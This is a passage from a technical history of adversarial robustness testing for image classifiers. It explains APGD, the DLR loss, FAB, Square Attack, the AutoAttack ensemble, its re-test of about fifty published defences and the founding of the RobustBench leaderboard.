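The second condition detects when an attack is cycling without making progress. Suppose the loss rises by 0.1 three times, falls by 0.3, and then repeats the pattern. Over 19 updates, 15 would raise the loss, which satisfies the 75% rule, but the attack would never exceed its earlier best loss.

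Large early steps let the attack explore the whole allowed set, and small later steps refine the best point found. Because the checkpoints are fractions of *N*, a longer run also explores for longer. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint is at iteration 220, so the first 100 iterations differ from a 100-iteration run.

Croce and Hein tested this on four models, trained on either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 with either Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training or a variant called TRADES. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and gave APGD budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations. At every budget, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD, and it almost always produced a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. PGD's loss tended to level off at a lower value, whatever the step size.

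A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that PGD has found the worst-case perturbation. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran 20 PGD steps of size ε/4 on a dataset of small clothing images and concluded that 20 steps were enough because the loss levelled off, but the fixed step size might equally have caused this.

In the implementation in Torchattacks, a library of adversarial attacks, each image in a batch has its own step size, which can shrink while the others stay large. The code counts an attack as successful if the model misclassifies the perturbed image at any iteration, even if the model correctly classifies the version with the highest loss.

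### Why large scores hide the gradient

A better step size is no use if the gradient is zero, and with cross-entropy this can happen merely because a model's class scores are large. A network turns its logits *z* into probabilities *pᵢ* by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. If *y* is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$
\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .
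$$

When the model is nearly certain of the correct class, 1 − *p_y* and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so every term in the gradient is tiny. Networks usually run in single precision, which rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so tiny entries would still work in exact arithmetic, but an entry rounded to zero has no sign and leaves its pixel unchanged.

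A four-class model might produce logits of (5, 3, 1, 0) for an image whose correct class is the first. The first two classes then have probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.12, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 changes the logits to (500, 300, 100, 0). The model still gives the same answer for every image, because the order of the scores is unchanged. But the second class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer stores as zero, and the whole gradient becomes zero.

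Multiplying by only 10 causes a subtler problem. The second probability is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision can hold, but *p_y* rounds to exactly 1. The first term of the gradient becomes zero while the others do not, so the gradient directs the attack to raise the wrong scores but not to lower the correct one. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) identifies both effects, underflow to zero and rounding, as a fundamental reason why gradient attacks overestimate robustness.

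Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues' *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019). They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves its predictions unchanged, and attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 images at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits alone sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy.

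They also tried six versions of PGD, as well as APGD, on the undivided model, all with cross-entropy. Each of the seven attacks lowered accuracy only to 78.94%, from 81.30% without an attack. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, which contains no exponentials, the best of the six PGD versions lowered it to 40.21%.

Nothing suggests that Atzmon and colleagues meant to hide the gradient. While revising their paper, they noticed that their models resisted PGD with a cross-entropy loss but not with a margin loss. They attributed this to large gradients at the decision boundary and added margin attacks to their evaluation, which saved them from a much larger error. They reported robust accuracy of 43.17%, about three points above the 40.22% that AutoAttack later found.

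The effect also occurs in other models. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a TRADES model by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and its accuracy under PGD changed markedly. They also showed that, for any correctly classified image, a large enough factor brings the correct class's probability arbitrarily close to 1.

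### The DLR loss

The Carlini-Wagner loss, or CW loss, is a margin loss (highest wrong score minus correct score), and it survives multiplication by 100 without trouble. Its value still grows and shrinks with the logits, though, so Croce and Hein point out that a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their remedy is to divide by another difference of logits:

$$
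\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},
$$

where *z*_π1 is the highest logit, *z*_π2 the second highest, and so on. Adding the same number to every logit cancels out in both differences, and multiplying every logit by the same positive number cancels out in the fraction. Neither change affects the model's decision, so neither should affect the attack. It lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when the model is wrong. For logits (4, 5, 1, 0), with the first class correct, it is 0.25.

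For an attack that targets the class *t*, the formula needs a different denominator:

$$
\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y,t)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.
$$

With the old denominator, if the target class ranked third, the loss for a correctly classified image would be −(*z*_π1 − *z*_π3)/(*z*_π1 − *z*_π3). This equals −1 whatever the pixels are, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. The table compares the losses on the two sets of logits used above.

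| Loss | Logits (5, 3, 1, 0) | Logits (500, 300, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| CW | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Targeted DLR, aiming at the second class | −0.444 | −0.444 |
| Targeted DLR, aiming at the third class | −0.889 | −0.889 |
| Targeted DLR, aiming at the fourth class | −1.111 | −1.111 |

The DLR formula needs at least three classes and its targeted form needs at least four, so neither works for a binary classifier.

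A less obvious weakness of DLR is that its value depends on the third-highest logit. If the logits go from (5, 3, 1, 0) to (5, 3, 0, 0), DLR improves from −0.5 to −0.4, although the correct class still leads by two points and the attack is no closer to causing an error. This may partly explain why DLR does slightly worse than the CW loss on many ordinary models. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same 100-iteration attack with several losses on 30 models. The CW loss gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR on all 30, by about a point or less on every model except that of Atzmon and colleagues, where CW gave 40.07% and DLR 45.10%. Even plain cross-entropy beat DLR on 12 of the 30.

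That seems to contradict Croce and Hein, who found DLR more stable. In their tests, CW was never better than DLR by more than 5 points but was up to 21 points worse. The largest gaps came from two CIFAR-10 models by Wang and Zhang, on which the best PGD version left robust accuracy at 52.56% and 56.71% with CW, but 38.23% and 35.15% with DLR. Neither model is among the 30 that Yu and colleagues tested. On present evidence, DLR is weaker than CW by a fraction of a point on most models and much stronger on a few. A tester facing an unknown defence should probably use DLR, or run both.

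Dividing by a difference of logits is one of several ways to remove the scale. Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but first divided the logits by the gap between the top two, so that (5, 3, 1, 0) and (500, 300, 100, 0) both become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0). The 2025 study refined this by recalculating the best scale before every iteration, which reduced the accuracy of the model by Atzmon and colleagues to 40.12%. Xu and colleagues replaced the logits with the cosines of angles inside the network, which cannot exceed 1.

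Targeting particular classes usually helps more than any of these refinements. Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD on the DLR loss, restarted five times, with a targeted version run once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted attack did better on 35 of 36 colour-image models, in one case by more than 12 points, but worse on six of nine models for handwritten digits. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack used nine runs rather than five.

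The trade-off persists on newer models. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that kept 70.28% accuracy with cross-entropy, 68.23% with DLR and 67.29% with targeted DLR. The targeted attack took about seven times as long as either of the others. Using cross-entropy to initialise the attack and DLR for the main run lowered accuracy to 67.67% without adding running time. The reverse order was weaker than DLR alone.

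### APGD against PGD on 43 models

Croce and Hein ran their main comparison on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. For each loss, they tried six versions of PGD, with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They then compared APGD with the PGD version that had done best on each model, which a tester could identify only after running all six.

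| Loss | Models on which APGD did at least as well as the best PGD version | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The first column of percentages is for the PGD version that was most often the strongest. APGD's average advantage over it is only one or two points, so a tester who happened to pick momentum and a step of ε/4 would usually have come close to APGD's result. The cross-entropy count of 32 includes two ties, both on models by Atzmon and colleagues. On another six models, trained for ℓ2 robustness, APGD with cross-entropy was never more than 0.05 points from the best PGD version.

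The best step size varies more than the averages show. The next table gives robust accuracy on four CIFAR-10 models. Mądry and colleagues trained the first with adversarial training, and Shafahi and colleagues trained the second with a version that needs less computation. Zhang and Wang trained the third with feature scattering, and Zhang and Xu trained the fourth with adversarial interpolation. The PGD columns are for PGD without momentum.

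| Model | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.28% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% | 41.64% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 37.29% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% | 37.54% |

A step of 2ε is the worst choice on the first two models and the best on the last two, by about nine points, so no single fixed step size would have worked well on all four.

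The last two rows also show that, with cross-entropy, PGD was stronger than APGD on 11 models. The difference was below 0.1 points on five of them and about 2 to 7 points on the other six, where the strongest attack was always plain PGD with a constant step of 2ε. Croce and Hein think it likely that these six defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient carefully stops working. A constant step of 2ε keeps moving the picture from one side of the allowed set to the other, which amounts to a random search partly guided by the gradient. APGD begins in the same way but halves the step when the loss fails to rise steadily, which helps on most models but ends the random search too early on these six.

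On the models that looked most robust, the loss mattered far more than the step size. For Zhang and Wang's model, APGD's step-size rule made the attack 4.72 points weaker than the best PGD version, while switching APGD from cross-entropy to targeted DLR made it 24.74 points stronger.

### What "parameter-free" means

APGD has many parameters, including the momentum weight of 0.75, the threshold of 0.75, the first step of 2ε, and the numbers 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 that place the checkpoints. Croce and Hein chose these values once and kept them for every dataset, model and norm they tested. AutoAttack's documentation, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, says "we fix all the hyperparameters of the attacks", which is more exact than "parameter-free" in the paper's title.

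Fixing the values in advance removes a source of error that the earlier re-tests had repeatedly exposed. A defence's designers can no longer weaken the test by picking a bad step size, either by accident or by stopping at the first one that makes their model look good. Two laboratories that attack the same model should also get nearly the same result.

But the values are based on experience with the defences that existed in early 2020, and no theorem guarantees that they will suit later ones. If they are wrong for some model, everyone who tests it will make the same mistake, and repeating the test will not reveal it. APGD also adjusts its step size only to the progress of the loss on each picture. It doesn't use any knowledge of how the defence works, so it is not an adaptive attack in the sense of the 2019 guidelines.

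Somebody who uses APGD alone still has to choose the number of iterations, the loss and the number of restarts. AutoAttack fixes these choices, with 100 iterations for each run. The default in Torchattacks is 10 iterations. With so few, the code first reviews the step size after two iterations and then after every iteration, which leaves almost none of the long exploratory phase. A paper that reports accuracy "under APGD" without the number of iterations and the loss omits much of what determines the result.

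The recipe also does not extend automatically to every threat model. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses APGD to make training examples under several norms. For an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, its attack moves only the pixel values with the largest gradient entries. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions do not require choosing how many values to move.

Neither invention helps when the gradient is uninformative. A defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the model's output shifts abruptly as the image changes. APGD with targeted DLR reduced the model's accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

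## 2020: the four-attack ensemble and the re-test of about fifty models

APGD sets its own step size and the DLR loss does not depend on the scale of a model's scores, but an attack that combines them still follows the gradient of a loss within a fixed budget. If that gradient is misleading, a better step size or loss may not help. Croce and Hein therefore combined APGD with two existing attacks that search differently. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. Croce and Hein called the combination AutoAttack and used it to re-test more than fifty published models.

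### FAB: stepping to the nearest boundary

Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB, a minimum-norm attack, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. For each image, FAB returns the smallest change it found that makes the model misclassify it. If that change has size 6/255, the image counts as misclassified at a budget of 8/255 but not at 4/255. One run of FAB therefore measures accuracy at several budgets, whereas PGD looks for any error within a chosen budget and has to be run again for each one.

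The decision boundary between two classes is the set of pictures to which the model gives equal scores for both. In a neural network this boundary is curved, so FAB uses the gradients at the current picture *x* to replace it with a flat one. If *c* is the correct class and *z* are the logits, the distance to the flat boundary with another class *l* is

$$
d_l=\frac{|z_l(x)-z_c(x)|}{\|\nabla z_l(x)-\nabla z_c(x)\|_q},
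$$

where *q* is 1 for an ℓ∞ attack and 2 for an ℓ2 attack. Suppose the correct class leads class A by 0.2 and class B by 0.3, and the denominators are 4 and 10. The distances are then 0.05 and 0.03, or about 12.8 and 7.7 brightness steps. B's boundary is nearer even though A has the higher score, and only B's lies within a budget of 8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both parts of the fraction by 100, so the distances stay the same. Large scores therefore cannot mislead FAB in the way they mislead an attack on the cross-entropy.

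FAB picks the nearest boundary and computes two changes, each the smallest that reaches it while keeping all pixel values valid. One change, δ⁽ᵏ⁾, starts from the current picture, and the other, δ_orig, starts from the original. The next picture is a weighted average of the two end points:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x^{(k+1)}&=(1-\alpha)\big(x^{(k)}+1.05\,\delta^{(k)}\big)+\alpha\big(x_{\text{orig}}+1.05\,\delta_{\text{orig}}\big),\\
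\alpha&=\min\!\left(\frac{\|\delta^{(k)}\|}{\|\delta^{(k)}\|+\|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|},\;0.1\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

The factor 1.05 makes the step overshoot the boundary slightly, because the flat approximation is never exact. The term with *x*_orig pulls the search back towards the original picture. If the current picture is 0.01 from the boundary and the original is 0.03 from it, the fraction is 0.25 and the cap reduces it to 0.1. The cap keeps the pull weak because the approximation is most accurate near the current picture.

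When the new picture fools the model, FAB records it if it is the closest so far, moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. This lets it follow the boundary towards smaller changes. At the end, FAB takes three interpolation steps along the line between its best result and the original, which shrink the change slightly further. DeepFool, an older attack that also treats the boundary as flat, does not move back towards the original and stops at the first picture that fools the model.

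Pang and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with their own loss function, and PGD on the cross-entropy left it with 90.2% accuracy. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning. PGD was slightly stronger than FAB on three models for a reduced version of ImageNet, where accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks averaged 26.91% with PGD and 27.83% with FAB.

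The original version of FAB needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which takes too much memory on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that handles the boundary with one chosen class at a time, although any wrong answer still counts as a success. The targeted version did better than the original on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, but worse on eight of nine handwritten-digit models.

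### Square Attack: random search without gradients

FAB ignores the length of the gradient but still needs its direction. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced an attack that needs only the model's class scores. In its ℓ∞ version, it first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and in each stripe it randomly raises or lowers each colour by ε. It then repeats a simple step:

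1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each of the three colours, choose at random whether to add 2ε or subtract 2ε throughout the square, and project the result back into the budget.
3. Keep the new picture if the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class has shrunk. Otherwise discard it.

The attack stops as soon as the model makes an error. Because each change adds or subtracts 2ε, every pixel value stays at the edge of its allowed range. For example, if the original value is 100 and ε is 8, the value is always 92 or 108. From 108, subtracting 16 gives 92, and adding 16 gives 124, which the projection returns to 108. The range is shorter for pixels whose original value is within ε of black or white.

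The squares shrink during the attack, as APGD's steps do, but on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack they start at 80% of the image's area, and their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the side of the square falls from 29 pixels to 4. The schedule comes from a version with 10,000 queries, which halves the area again at 6,000 and 8,000. AutoAttack stops at 5,000, so it never uses the smallest squares.

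Squares suit most image classifiers, which slide small filters across the picture, each reading one square patch at a time. A filter is affected most when the change fills its whole patch. If the attack changes 36 pixels and the filters read 3 × 3 patches, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square, or the nearest possible shape, contains the most. In a test on an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

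An ℓ2 budget limits the total change across the image, so a larger change in one place requires a smaller one elsewhere. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack therefore picks two windows, erases the existing change in one and uses the freed budget in the other.

Square Attack can beat white-box attacks even though it uses less information about the model. Mądry and colleagues had trained their digit classifier for an ℓ∞ budget. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. PGD had needed 10,000 starts to reduce the logit-squeezing model's accuracy to 5.0%, and one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 2.6%. Square Attack was slightly weaker than PGD on the clean-logit-pairing model, leaving 6.1% accuracy against PGD's 4.1%. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues adjusted the initial size of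 the squares, using 5% of the image on ImageNet, 30% on the logit-pairing models and 80% on the standard robust digit models, whereas AutoAttack always uses 80%.

### The protocol and its cost

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Skipping the rest saves time without changing the worst-case score, because an image counts as a failure once any attack succeeds. The last column of the table gives the number of passes through the network for an image that withstands all four attacks. Each iteration takes two passes in APGD and three in FAB, and each query in Square Attack takes one.

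| Order | Attack | Runs per picture | Length of each run | Passes per surviving picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
| 2 | APGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 2,700 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The target classes are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, where a targeted attack could miss a class that is easy to reach despite its low starting score.

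A more robust model takes longer to test because more images go through all four attacks. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. A CIFAR-10 model with 62.82% robust accuracy took 11.8 hours, and a model of the same design with 78.80% under the ℓ2 budget took 15.1 hours. A small ImageNet model with 25.31% took 1.6 hours on 5,000 images. Although the attacks make random choices, results across four random seeds had a standard deviation of at most 0.018 points.

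Much of the ensemble's running time may be wasted on a model that doesn't disrupt gradients. In *Less is more* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained models, FAB and Square Attack took about three quarters of the running time but broke at most an additional 0.2% of the images after APGD. On a fourth model, which disrupts gradients, Square Attack broke about another 10%, and FAB again added nothing.

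Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models and keeping the full set for models that may be masking their gradients. But testers often learn about the masking from Square Attack, which the shorter test omits. AutoAttack's code now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. The two-attack test makes more sense as a quick check during development. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which proposes a defence, describes using it this way and running all four attacks later.

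### The re-test of 49 deterministic models

Croce and Hein collected models from 35 papers, most from recent leading conferences. They downloaded the models, asked the authors for them, or retrained them from published code. Of the 49 models without random components, 43 were designed for an ℓ∞ budget and six for an ℓ2 budget. They re-tested the models on the complete test sets for digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

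Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 models. The median reduction was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 models lost more than 10 points, and eight lost more than 30. Six models had a robust accuracy of about 1% or less. The largest drop was for a digit classifier by Taghanaki and colleagues, whose robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero.

The one exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with the 52.84% that AutoAttack measured. Their evaluation used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which required far more computation than AutoAttack. A careful evaluation in 2019 could therefore match AutoAttack, but readers could not easily tell which papers contained one.

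The errors were large enough to reverse the rankings. The next table lists the five models with the highest reported scores among the 25 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, followed by the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, model 1 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% |
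| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Wang and Zhang, model 2 | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Mądry and colleagues' model ranked 17th of the 25 by reported accuracy but 10th when tested with AutoAttack, even though its own score also fell. Four of the five models with the highest reported accuracy were less robust than it was. The most robust models all used variations of adversarial training, and the top two, by Carmon and colleagues and by Alayrac and colleagues, were also trained on additional data.

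### What each attack contributed

No single attack was the strongest on every model, so none could replace the full ensemble. APGD with targeted DLR came closest, giving a robust accuracy below the published figure for 45 of the 49 models. FAB did so for 39, APGD with cross-entropy for 21 and Square Attack for 17. Each attack performed poorly on some models, as in the following examples (all but the last are for CIFAR-10).

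| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Worst case per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Wang and Zhang, model 1 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
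| Jang and colleagues, digits | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

On Mądry and colleagues' model, the three gradient-based attacks agreed to within half a percentage point, so a tester could have used any of them. PGD had already failed on Pang and colleagues' model in the tests of FAB. APGD with cross-entropy also failed there despite its automatic step size, leaving 89.48% accuracy, but switching to targeted DLR reduced accuracy to zero. On Chan and colleagues' model, both versions of APGD worked, while FAB and Square Attack failed badly.

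Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine digit models and tied for strongest on the ninth. On Jang and colleagues' model, it beat the best gradient-based attack by more than five points. It did much worse on colour images, overestimating robust accuracy by between 10 and 12 points on the five CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ2 budget.

The attacks also succeed on different pictures. For Kim and Wang's model, fewer pictures survived all four attacks than survived any single one. The gap was larger for Wang and Zhang's model, where 29.10% of pictures survived FAB, the best single attack, but only 26.93% survived all four. A tester who ran only FAB would have counted 217 of the 10,000 pictures as safe even though another attack had broken them.

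FAB was the strongest single attack on only five of the 49 models. For four of these five, the reported robustness was more than 20 points too high. FAB was most useful in 2020 on flawed defences that still had informative gradients. Melis and colleagues may have found so little use for it because they tested three sound defences and one whose output jumps too abruptly for FAB to work at all.

Croce and Hein also compared each attack with the best single attack on the same model and recorded the largest gap:

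- APGD with targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind.
- FAB was up to 59 points behind. On that model it did not break a single picture.
- APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind on Pang and colleagues' model.
- Square Attack was also 89 points behind on one model, an earlier defence by Pang and colleagues (2019). It left 88.55% accuracy there, while APGD with targeted DLR left 0.01%. The paper's text gives Square Attack's worst gap as 70 points, which overlooks this result in its own appendix.

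Targeted DLR was therefore the safest choice for anyone who could run only one attack. Its result could still be off by almost 12 points, and a user could not have detected the error from the attack's output alone.

### Randomised defences

The re-test used a modified version of AutoAttack for randomised models. At each step, APGD averaged 20 gradients computed at the same point (the EoT method). It ran once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the untargeted DLR loss. Square Attack ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000 and accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes through the model. Croce and Hein left out FAB because it stops on or just beyond the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer. They then classified each altered picture five times and, for each original, kept the version that had fooled the model most often.

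The sample comprised six models, three of them tested at two budgets, which made nine cases.

| Model | Budget | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| Yang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, without it | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
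| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% |

All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. Attacks using cross-entropy were the strongest in every case, although that loss is less reliable on deterministic models. These attacks keep lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, so the model is more likely to misclassify the input again on the next random draw.

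These nine cases are weaker evidence for the modified attack than they seem. For the six JEM cases, Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 with the ordinary deterministic attacks and reused the altered pictures on JEM-1 and JEM-10. They also had to estimate the reported figures for these models because the original paper gave robust accuracy only in plots. Croce and Hein tested the two models by Yang and colleagues on 1,000 pictures and without Square Attack because the models were so slow. Only the model by Wang and colleagues went through the full randomised procedure, and it had one of the smallest reductions.

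The published code differs from this procedure. According to *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the code's option for randomised models runs APGD with cross-entropy and then with DLR, but does not run Square Attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, their modified copy of the code, that the original evaluates each altered picture only once, so an attack can stop at a change that fooled the model by luck and would fail on the next try. They conclude that AutoAttack underperforms on models with random outputs, and they changed how it selects pictures.

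### A minimal test

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should face, not as the strongest possible attack. Their reason was that it had worked on every model they tried, without tuning and with moderate computation. Other researchers largely adopted the proposal. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and uses the same four attacks.

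The sample could not show how common broken defences were in the literature as a whole, because several authors did not reply to requests or could not supply a model or code, and their models may have been better or worse than the rest. The smallest reductions are also uncertain, since some of the original papers had used only part of the test set. The choice of images could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point, as for three of the 49 models, but not a difference of 30 points.

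AutoAttack's design depended partly on the models in the re-test. Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions of APGD and FAB after comparing them with the untargeted ones on 45 of the same 49 models. The results may therefore slightly overstate how well AutoAttack would perform on defences not yet invented. The overlap does not weaken the case against the broken defences, because every successful attack produced an altered image that anyone can check.

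Where AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than had been published, the re-test showed that the published figure was too high, but not how close AutoAttack had come to the true value. A certificate can show how close an attack came, but few of the 49 models were trained with methods designed to provide one. On one CIFAR-10 model, giving Square Attack ten restarts and 10,000 queries reduced the model's accuracy under that attack from 20.44% to 8.0%, measured on 500 images. In 2022, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reported lower robust accuracy than existing attacks had found on nearly 50 widely used models, with about a tenth of the iterations.

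## 2020 to 2021: how RobustBench was set up and what it admits

The re-test of about fifty models went out of date whenever somebody published a new defence. Croce also kept a running list of AutoAttack results online, which grew into RobustBench in 2020. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's code repository to June 2020, and the paper appeared that October.

The seven founders worked at the University of Tübingen, EPFL, Princeton and Purdue. Four of them (Croce, Hein, Andriushchenko and Flammarion) had also helped invent the attacks the board runs. In the 2020 paper, Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beat it on many models using a similar amount of compute. In April 2026 the board still used AutoAttack.

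RobustBench is cheap to run. GitHub hosts the website and code for free, and the research groups run the attacks on their own machines. In 2021 the models took up 24 GB, on a storage plan that cost two dollars a month.

### Datasets, budgets and corruptions

RobustBench began with two boards, both for CIFAR-10, and later added the others in the table.

| Dataset | Changes to the picture | Test pictures |
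|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, ℓ2, 0.5 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | common corruptions | 10,000, each in 75 damaged versions |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | common corruptions | 10,000, each in 75 damaged versions |
| ImageNet | adversarial, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet | common corruptions | 5,000, each in 75 damaged versions |

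ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 pictures, too many for AutoAttack, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and use the same ones for every model. ImageNet models also crop and resize pictures in different ways, so attackers do not search quite the same space for each. Croce and colleagues treat the cropping and resizing as a design choice, like the choice of network. The same model's ordinary accuracy also varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight pictures, between versions of the underlying libraries.

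RobustBench's corruption boards test models on ordinary kinds of damage, such as fog or noise, while its other boards test worst-case changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the corruption test. RobustBench applies 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity and reports the average accuracy over all the damaged pictures. The column is still called "robust accuracy", although no attacker chooses the worst version of each picture. On the CIFAR-10 boards, an ordinary undefended model scores 73.46% on corruptions and zero under the ℓ∞ attack.

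Adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions on average, but not to every kind. In a demonstration with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the undefended model and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. A model's rank on one leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to its rank on the other. Training on the corruptions used in the test can also raise a model's corruption score, and one CIFAR-10 entry notes that the model was trained with Gaussian noise, one of the 15 kinds tested.

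### Three entry rules

The same few obstacles recurred in the re-tests of 2017 to 2020, and RobustBench excludes defences that depend on them. Croce and colleagues give a separate reason for each exclusion rule.

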